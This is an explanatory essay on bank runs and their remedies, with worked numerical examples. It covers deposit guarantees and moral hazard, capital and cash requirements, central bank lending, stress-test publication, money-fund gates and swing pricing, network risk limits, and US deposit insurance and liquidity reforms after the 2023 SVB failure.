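In the first creditors' game, staying pays 12 if the other creditor stays and 4 if not, while withdrawing pays 10 or 7. Suppose the government guarantees each creditor at least 10. Staying then pays 12 if the other creditor stays and 10 if not, while withdrawing pays 10 either way. Staying never pays less than withdrawing, so both creditors stay, the asset pays its full 24, and the government pays nothing.

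This works only if creditors fully believe in the guarantee. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that the government will pay. If one withdraws, the other gets 7 on average by staying and 8.5 by withdrawing, so a run is still an equilibrium. But a creditor now needs to be only 43% sure that the other will stay to be willing to stay too, down from 60% without the guarantee. If they think the chance is 90%, 13% is enough.

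Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, suffered a run in September 2007 even though its depositors had partial insurance. The scheme covered the first £2,000 in full and 90% of the next £33,000, so most savers could still lose money by waiting. Depositors stopped queuing to withdraw after the government guaranteed all the bank's deposits.

A delay in payment can also give insured depositors a reason to run, since someone with bills due soon may not want to wait for an insurer to check its records. A rule adopted in 2016 requires the largest American banks to keep systems that can identify insured depositors within 24 hours of a failure. The FDIC now proposes to drop this rule and identify insured depositors itself, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026). The change will do no harm if the agency's own systems are as fast.

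A guarantee against panic cannot raise the value of bad assets. If the creditors' asset would pay only 14 even when held to maturity, the government loses 6 whatever the creditors do. This is why the Irish guarantee of 2008 was expensive.

The main objection to deposit insurance is that it encourages banks to take risks. Suppose a bank has 10 of equity and 100 of insured deposits that pay no interest. It can make loans that return 112 for certain, or take a gamble that returns 130 or 80 with equal probability. The gamble returns only 105 on average, but the owners get an average of 15 from it, compared with 12 from the safe loans, because the insurer covers the shortfall of 20 if the gamble fails. Uninsured depositors who knew about the gamble would leave or demand a higher return, but insurance removes their reason to do so.

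American savings and loan associations gambled this way in the 1980s. Many were already insolvent but could still attract insured deposits, and their failures cost taxpayers about $124 billion. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2002) found that countries with explicit deposit insurance had more banking crises, especially where institutions were weak. Countries with fragile banks may also be more likely to adopt insurance, so this correlation probably overstates the harm.

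Capital requirements are one way to discourage such gambling. If the bank in the example had 20 of equity and 90 of deposits, its owners would get 22 from the safe loans and only 20 on average from the gamble, so they would choose the loans. Insurance may also weaken depositors' discipline of banks less than the objection implies. Correia and colleagues found that many depositors kept their money in visibly weak American banks long before federal deposit insurance existed.

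### Capital and cash

Vives uses a simple balance sheet to calculate how much protection equity and cash give a bank with uninsured creditors. Suppose the bank funds 10 of cash and 100 of loans with 100 of short-term debt and 10 of equity. Each unit of loans eventually returns θ. To raise 1 quickly, the bank must sell loans that would have paid 1.25, a fire-sale penalty of 0.25. Creditors withdraw if they think the bank is more than 20% likely to fail.

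The bank is insolvent if θ is below 0.90, because its loans then pay less than the 90 of debt that its cash doesn't cover. A run can make it fail even at much higher returns. When private signals are very precise, the marginal creditor considers every share of withdrawals equally likely. She is indifferent between withdrawing and staying when the chance of failure is 20%, so at that point the bank can survive withdrawals of at most 80% of its debt.

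If creditors withdraw 80, the bank has 10 in cash and must raise 70 by selling loans that would have paid 87.5. It still owes 20 to those who stayed. Its loans must be worth 107.5 in total for it to survive, so the run threshold is 1.075. A bank whose loans would return 1.07 fails, even though without the run it could have repaid everyone and kept 17 for its owners.

| Balance sheet | Insolvent if θ is below | Fails through a run if θ is below |
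|---|---|---|
| Debt 100, equity 10, cash 10, loans 100 | 0.90 | 1.075 |
| Debt 100, equity 10, cash 20, loans 90 | 0.889 | 1.056 |
| Debt 90, equity 20, cash 10, loans 100 | 0.80 | 0.955 |

Adding ten units of equity helps far more here than adding ten units of cash. Extra cash reduces fire sales, but the bank has to give up loans to hold it. Extra equity replaces debt, so the bank has fewer creditors to repay and fewer who can run.

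Vives nevertheless wants a minimum for both equity and cash. Suppose a regulator wants the bank to be solvent whenever the return θ is at least 0.85 and safe from runs whenever it is at least 1.00. A bank with 110 of total funding just meets both targets with equity of 11.8 and cash of 31.4 (about 12% and 32% of its debt). If the regulator set only the equity requirement, the bank could cut its cash to 10, and the run threshold would rise to 1.05. If it set only the cash ratio, the bank could cut its equity to 5, and would then be insolvent at any return below about 0.93.

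Equity and cash are also partial substitutes. A bank with 10 of cash could meet both targets with equity of 16.25. But the ratio of the run threshold to the insolvency threshold depends on the ratio of cash to debt, the fire-sale penalty and the creditors' caution, so equity can change it only by changing the ratio of cash to debt.

If the fire-sale penalty rises from 0.25 to 0.30, the minimum cash ratio for the same two targets rises from 32% to 51%, but the minimum equity ratio, surprisingly, falls from 12% to 9%. The extra cash that protects the bank from runs also protects it from insolvency, so it needs less equity. A regulator would have to know the penalty quite accurately to use this result, and penalties change fastest in a crisis.

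Holding more cash can make a bank with almost no equity more likely to become insolvent, because the bank pays interest on money that earns nothing. For example, if a bank has 1 of equity, borrows 100 and must repay 105, raising its cash from 10 to 20 increases the gross return it needs on its other assets to stay solvent from 1.044 to 1.049.

Some evidence supports Vives's concern with both sides of the balance sheet. He cites Ratnovski and Huang (2009), who found that, among the 72 largest commercial banks in OECD countries, those with more capital and liquid assets and less wholesale funding came through the financial crisis in better shape, though they may also have been better managed in other ways. A liquidity rule can still miss the relevant risk. The investment bank Bear Stearns was subject to a rule designed for the loss of unsecured funding, but it collapsed in 2008 when lenders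 refused to renew loans secured on its assets.

These rules reduce lending. To eliminate runs on solvent banks in the example, a regulator would have to require cash equal to 80% of debt, leaving only 30 of the original 110 for loans. Cash requirements can also harm the markets where banks sell assets. In a model by Malherbe (2011), which Vives cites, buyers become suspicious when a bank with plenty of cash sells assets, since it probably doesn't need the money. They offer less, and the market other banks rely on may dry up.

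### Lending to a solvent bank

A loan from the central bank can let a bank avoid a fire sale. In 1873 the journalist Walter Bagehot argued that the central bank should lend to banks that were illiquid but solvent. Critics later replied that a modern bank cannot be both, because other banks will lend to it if it is solvent.

Rochet and Vives (2004) defended Bagehot in *Coordination Failures and the Lender of Last Resort* with a model that has only one equilibrium. A lender who thinks a bank is sound may still refuse to fund it because she fears others will refuse. In Vives's balance sheet, this happens to every bank with a return between 0.90 and 1.075.

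Suppose θ is 1.00 and creditors withdraw 60. After using its cash, the bank must raise 50 by selling loans that would have paid 62.5. The remaining 37.5 doesn't cover the 40 it still owes. If the central bank instead lends it 50 interest-free, the bank keeps all its loans, repays everyone and still has its 10 of equity. If creditors know in advance that it can borrow on these terms, the run threshold falls to 0.90 and they have no reason to run on a solvent bank.

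Bagehot recommended a high interest rate so that banks would borrow from the central bank only when they had to. A high rate reduces the protection against runs. At a rate of 5%, the run threshold in the example is 0.935, which is still much better than 1.075. At 25%, the loan would be no better than a fire sale.

The harder problem is telling which banks are solvent. If θ is really 0.85 and the central bank lends 90, all the creditors can leave with their money, but the loans pay only 85 and the central bank loses 5. Without its help, the creditors would have borne the loss. Good collateral protects the central bank, but then the loss falls on creditors who didn't leave in time, or on the deposit insurer.

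Banks may also refuse to borrow from a central bank because others would take it as a sign of trouble. The run on Northern Rock began after the BBC reported that the bank had asked the Bank of England for emergency help. Vives cites Armantier and colleagues (2011), who found that during the financial crisis banks in the United States paid more to borrow from the Term Auction Facility than they would have at the Federal Reserve's discount window. Many banks borrowed through each auction, so no single borrower stood out. Banks paid a larger premium to avoid the window when the interbank market was under more stress, which is when a bad signal would do the most damage.

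The auctions partly addressed this stigma, but they are held on a schedule, and a bank facing a run may not be able to wait. The best evidence that emergency loans save banks still comes from comparing the Atlanta Federal Reserve, which lent freely during the Depression, with the St. Louis Federal Reserve, which was reluctant to lend.

### Publishing stress tests

A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a severe recession. Supervisors can use the results privately, but if they publish them, all creditors see the same signal. In Vives's model, a more precise public signal makes a crisis less likely when prospects are good and more likely when they are bad.

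The simple run game from earlier shows the size of the effect. Private errors again have a standard deviation of 0.05 and *c*/*b* is 0.4.

| Standard deviation of the published result's error | Run threshold if the reported θ is 0.2 | Run threshold if the reported θ is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.24 |

Creditors rely more on a test when it is more accurate, so greater accuracy protects a bank with a good result and endangers one with a bad result. A bank with a true θ of 0.5 that mistakenly scored 0.2 would survive after the less accurate test but fail after the more accurate one.

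Events in 2007 fit this mechanism. The ABX index, launched in January 2006, tracked the price of insuring securities backed by subprime mortgages. Before it existed, investors had no common measure of what these securities were worth. The index fell sharply in 2007, and in August lenders ran on the vehicles that held such assets. Vives points out that vehicles fully insured by large banks shrank less than the others. Their lenders had little reason to fear that other lenders would withdraw, so the difference suggests that bad news alone didn't cause the run, although the insurance also gave them less reason to fear the bad news itself.

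If creditors cannot tell weak banks from strong ones, they may run on both. Publishing supervisors' assessments can protect the strong banks, and even the weak ones as long as the differences between banks are moderate. Supervisors who expect to publish also find it harder to ignore a failing bank.

In May 2009 American supervisors published stress test results for 19 large banks and told ten of them to raise $75 billion in capital between them. Markets calmed down even though the tests had found shortfalls. The Treasury had promised capital to any bank that could not raise its own, so the announcement improved the banks' fundamentals as well as the information about them. European supervisors had no comparable backing for their test in July 2011. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed it comfortably but needed a rescue that October.

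The two cases differ in many ways, but both are consistent with Vives's advice to set disclosure and prudential rules together. In his model, a more precise public signal should often come with a higher cash requirement. A supervisor who cannot help a bank that fails its test has good reason to hesitate before publishing the result, but if supervisors published only good results, those results would soon stop being informative.

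### Gates and swing pricing

A gate lets an investment fund temporarily stop withdrawals. It resembles the suspension of payments that prevents runs in the Diamond–Dybvig model, where patient depositors don't mind waiting. Investors in money market funds, which hold very short-term debt, usually do mind, because companies use these funds almost like bank accounts.

Suppose a company has money in a fund that can impose a gate, which blocks withdrawals for ten days. Moving the money to a safer fund would cost 0.1%, and being locked in would cost 5%. Even a 3% chance of a gate is then reason to leave, because the expected cost of staying is 0.15%. Each withdrawal uses up some of the fund's liquid assets and makes a gate more likely, which gives the remaining investors more reason to leave. The gate therefore creates a complementarity even if the fund's assets lose no value.

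American rules adopted in 2014 came close to this example. They allowed a money fund to impose a gate or a fee on withdrawals once its weekly liquid assets, those it could turn into cash within five business days, fell below 30% of its total assets. Investors could check the figure every day on the fund's website. In two weeks of March 2020, publicly offered institutional prime funds, which buy company and bank debt for large investors, lost about 30% of their assets, although no fund imposed a gate. Li and colleagues (2021) found that outflows accelerated as a fund's liquid assets approached the 30% limit.

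A fund that is short of liquid assets is more fragile with or without a gate, so part of this pattern would probably have appeared anyway. But the limit also affected managers. Some sold longer-term assets to stay above it instead of using their cash, even though the rule was meant to ensure that funds had cash for emergencies. The outflows slowed after the Federal Reserve offered to finance purchases of the funds' assets.

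In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American funds, removed the gates and ended the link between liquid assets and fees. It also raised the minimum share of weekly liquid assets from 30% to 50%. Institutional prime funds must now charge departing investors for the cost of selling assets when net withdrawals exceed 5% in a day, unless that cost is negligible.

Swing pricing uses the same principle by adjusting the price investors receive when they leave. In the earlier example of a fund whose assets lose 5% in a quick sale, 20 of 100 investors withdrew 1 each, which left 0.987 for each investor who stayed. If the fund had paid the leavers 0.95 each, it would have needed to raise only 19, by selling assets worth 20. The other 80 investors would still have had 1 each, so they would have had no reason to rush to leave too.

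Jin and colleagues (2022) studied British corporate bond funds and found smaller outflows during market stress at funds whose pricing rules, such as swing pricing, charge departing investors for the cost of the sales they cause. Funds have difficulty estimating this cost correctly and in time. If a fund charges 2% when the true cost is 5%, investors keep some of the advantage of leaving early. Timing is a problem for American funds, which often receive the day's final orders after they have set the price. The SEC proposed requiring swing pricing at money market funds but chose liquidity fees instead.

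Banks cannot easily copy the idea, because depositors want an account that is worth the same amount every day. A deposit that paid only 95% of its face value in a run would not give them that.

### Limits on risk in a network

These tools mostly concern one institution and its creditors. *Optimal Regulation and Investment Incentives in Financial Networks* (Jackson and Pernoud, 2025) studies how a regulator should limit risk when banks owe each other money.

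Suppose banks A and B each have 100 to invest. B owes A 100, and A owes outsiders 50. Per 100 invested, a safe asset returns 105, while a risky one returns 200 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. A default destroys 30. To be sure of paying its debt, B would have to put about 95 into the safe asset and give up 14.3 of expected return. That would save 12 in expected default costs at B and another 12 at A, which fails if B doesn't pay. Society would gain because the total saving of 24 exceeds the 14.3 given up. But B would take the risk even if its owners had to bear all the costs of its own default, because they would still ignore the 12 saved at A.

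Banks in such a network also want to take the same risks as their counterparties, because a bank gains more from its own success when its counterparties have also succeeded and can pay what they owe. Jackson and Pernoud call this risk matching. It does not depend on bailouts, so governments would still have to deal with it even if they could commit never to bail anyone out.

Limits are most needed when banks' risks are moderately correlated. Suppose ten core banks lend to one another, and each bank's investments have a 10% chance of failing. A bank whose own investments succeed can survive three defaults by the others, but not four. In the table, either no bank's investments fail or a fixed number of banks suffer losses together.

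| Banks hit together | Chance of this | Banks that default | Expected defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 33% | 3 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 25% | 10 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 14% | 10 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 10% | 10 | 1.0 |

The other banks can absorb the losses when two or three of the ten fail, and when all ten are hit together there is no healthy bank left for the failures to spread to. Between these extremes, failures are common and large enough to bring down banks that had done well.

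I don't think the last row is an argument for leaving highly correlated banks alone, and the model gives little support for doing so outside its assumptions.

It assumes that a default does the same damage no matter how many other banks fail. If ten failures at once do more than ten times the damage of one, as the Depression suggests, high correlation is the most dangerous case.

The best rules can also treat identical banks differently. Suppose three core banks each have 100 to invest, and owe 90 to outsiders and 10 to each other. The safe asset returns 100, and the risky one returns 109 with probability 0.99. If two banks' investments fail together, their defaults cause the third to default. Each default costs 500.

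| Rule | Expected cost in lost returns and defaults |
|---|---|
| No limits | 22.5 |
| Every bank puts 90 into the safe asset | 21.4 |
| Two banks invest only in the safe asset, the third is free | 20.8 |

Under the last rule, the free bank sometimes fails, but the other two can survive its failure. The gain over equal treatment is small here, and treating the banks unequally would be hard to defend in court. Jackson and Pernoud suggest that a regulator could instead base the rule on slight differences between banks, for example by setting a size limit.

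A bank's size is not always a good guide to its importance. One measure of importance is how much expected default costs would fall if the bank invested more safely. Suppose a hub bank and many smaller banks owe one another money and all hold the same risky asset. Making the hub's investments safe may achieve nothing, because the hub will fail anyway when the smaller banks default on it. Making a small bank's investments safe saves at least that bank, if it can survive the hub's default.

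Jackson and Pernoud favour limiting a bank's investments when the lost returns would be small relative to the bank's importance. When the lost returns would be large, they favour letting banks invest freely and rescuing only the important ones. A regulator would need to know every bank's debts and investments to apply this rule. The analysis also assumes a fixed equilibrium, normally the one with the fewest defaults, so it doesn't cover a loss of confidence.

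### March 2023 and the reforms since

On Sunday 12 March 2023, the American authorities guaranteed all deposits at SVB and Signature, including those above the insurance limit of $250,000. The Federal Reserve also opened a programme that lent to eligible banks for up to a year against Treasury and similar bonds. It accepted the bonds at face value, even if they would have sold for much less.

The earlier bank, with 90 of deposits and bonds that had fallen from 100 to 77, could now borrow enough to repay every depositor without selling anything. But the loan would cost about 5%, more than the bonds earn, so the bank would still lose money every year. The programme gave such a bank time, during which interest rates might fall or its owners might add capital.

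The guarantee formally covered only two banks that had already failed. Depositors elsewhere had to guess whether the authorities would do the same for them, and runs continued at other banks on the Monday. First Republic failed on 1 May. Alexander (2023) reported in *FDIC scrutinised over move to cover all SVB deposits* that by December an advisory panel was questioning whether the authorities had needed to cover SVB's uninsured deposits to prevent contagion. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the guarantee, and the Monday runs support both sides because they show that contagion was a real danger and that the guarantee did not end it at once.

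Large depositors may now expect the same treatment next time. A guarantee that they only half believe gives them less reason to watch the bank but leaves a run possible.

*Private-sector deposit insurance is reemerging. Can it work?* (Wack, 2026) describes a plan by community banks to offer private cover above the formal deposit insurance limit, which was still $250,000 in September 2026. Private deposit insurers have a patchy record, and a panic can bring them claims from many banks at once.

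Senators Bill Hagerty and Angela Alsobrooks proposed a deposit insurance limit of $20 million for business accounts that pay no interest, then reduced it to $10 million, according to American Banker's *House gives deposit insurance reform another try*. Large banks opposed the $10 million version. The March 2026 bill would instead give the FDIC six months to decide whether to raise the limit for some accounts, to at most $5 million, as Mueller (2026) reported in *Lawmakers introduce revamped bipartisan deposit insurance bill*. Kennedy and Wilcox, in *Even amended, the Hagerty-Alsobrooks bill remains the wrong answer*, would rather revive a temporary guarantee of such accounts when a crisis requires it.

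A temporary guarantee avoids encouraging risk in normal times, but only if banks don't expect it. A permanent deposit insurance limit of $5 million would let many small firms keep their payroll money in one bank without worrying that other depositors will run. It would do less to deter the largest depositors, who were the most likely to run in 2023. SVB's ten largest deposit accounts held $13.3 billion in total.

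Congress did pass a narrower change in the summer of 2026. Ludwig (2026), in *Congress has leveled the deposit playing field for community banks*, welcomed its provisions on reciprocal deposits, which let a bank divide a large deposit among other banks and receive similar amounts in return. A customer with $1 million can be fully insured through four banks while dealing with only one. This widens coverage without raising the insurance limit, but it leaves much the same question about who will monitor the banks.

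Liquidity reform has centred on the discount window. Large banks must hold enough liquid assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals under stress, and regulators are considering whether to count what a bank could borrow at the window toward this requirement. In June, FDIC chair Travis Hill argued that SVB had shown that banks can't always sell securities fast enough, but acknowledged that nobody had solved the stigma problem (Ni, 2026, *FDIC floats counting discount window borrowing toward liquidity*). In October, *Imminent US shake-up of LCR slated to include discount window* (Bautzer, 2026) reported that a proposal was close. The following week, *Former Richmond Fed chief to oppose discount window reform* (Koroes, 2026) reported that Jeffrey Lacker, a former president of the Richmond Federal Reserve, planned to call the idea "unwise".

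On Vives's balance sheet, adding 10 units of cash lowers the run threshold from 1.075 to 1.056, while dependable access to central bank loans at 5% lowers it further, to 0.935, and leaves the bank free to lend. The loans have this effect only if the bank has pledged its assets in advance and creditors believe it will borrow in time. If stigma makes the bank wait, a rule that lets it hold less cash in exchange for unused borrowing capacity could leave it more exposed to a run than before.

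The Federal Reserve has sent mixed signals about that preparation. Its supervisory principles of early 2026 favoured funding from the Federal Home Loan Banks, government-sponsored lenders owned by their member banks, over readiness to use the discount window (Kirkel and Xiao, 2026, *Fed fractures post-SVB consensus on emergency liquidity*). In September its vice chair, Philip Jefferson, outlined work to modernise the window and coordinate it with those lenders (Campbell, 2026, *Fed's Jefferson*). Coordination matters because a bank that has pledged its bonds to a Home Loan Bank may be unable to move them to the Federal Reserve on the day of a run.
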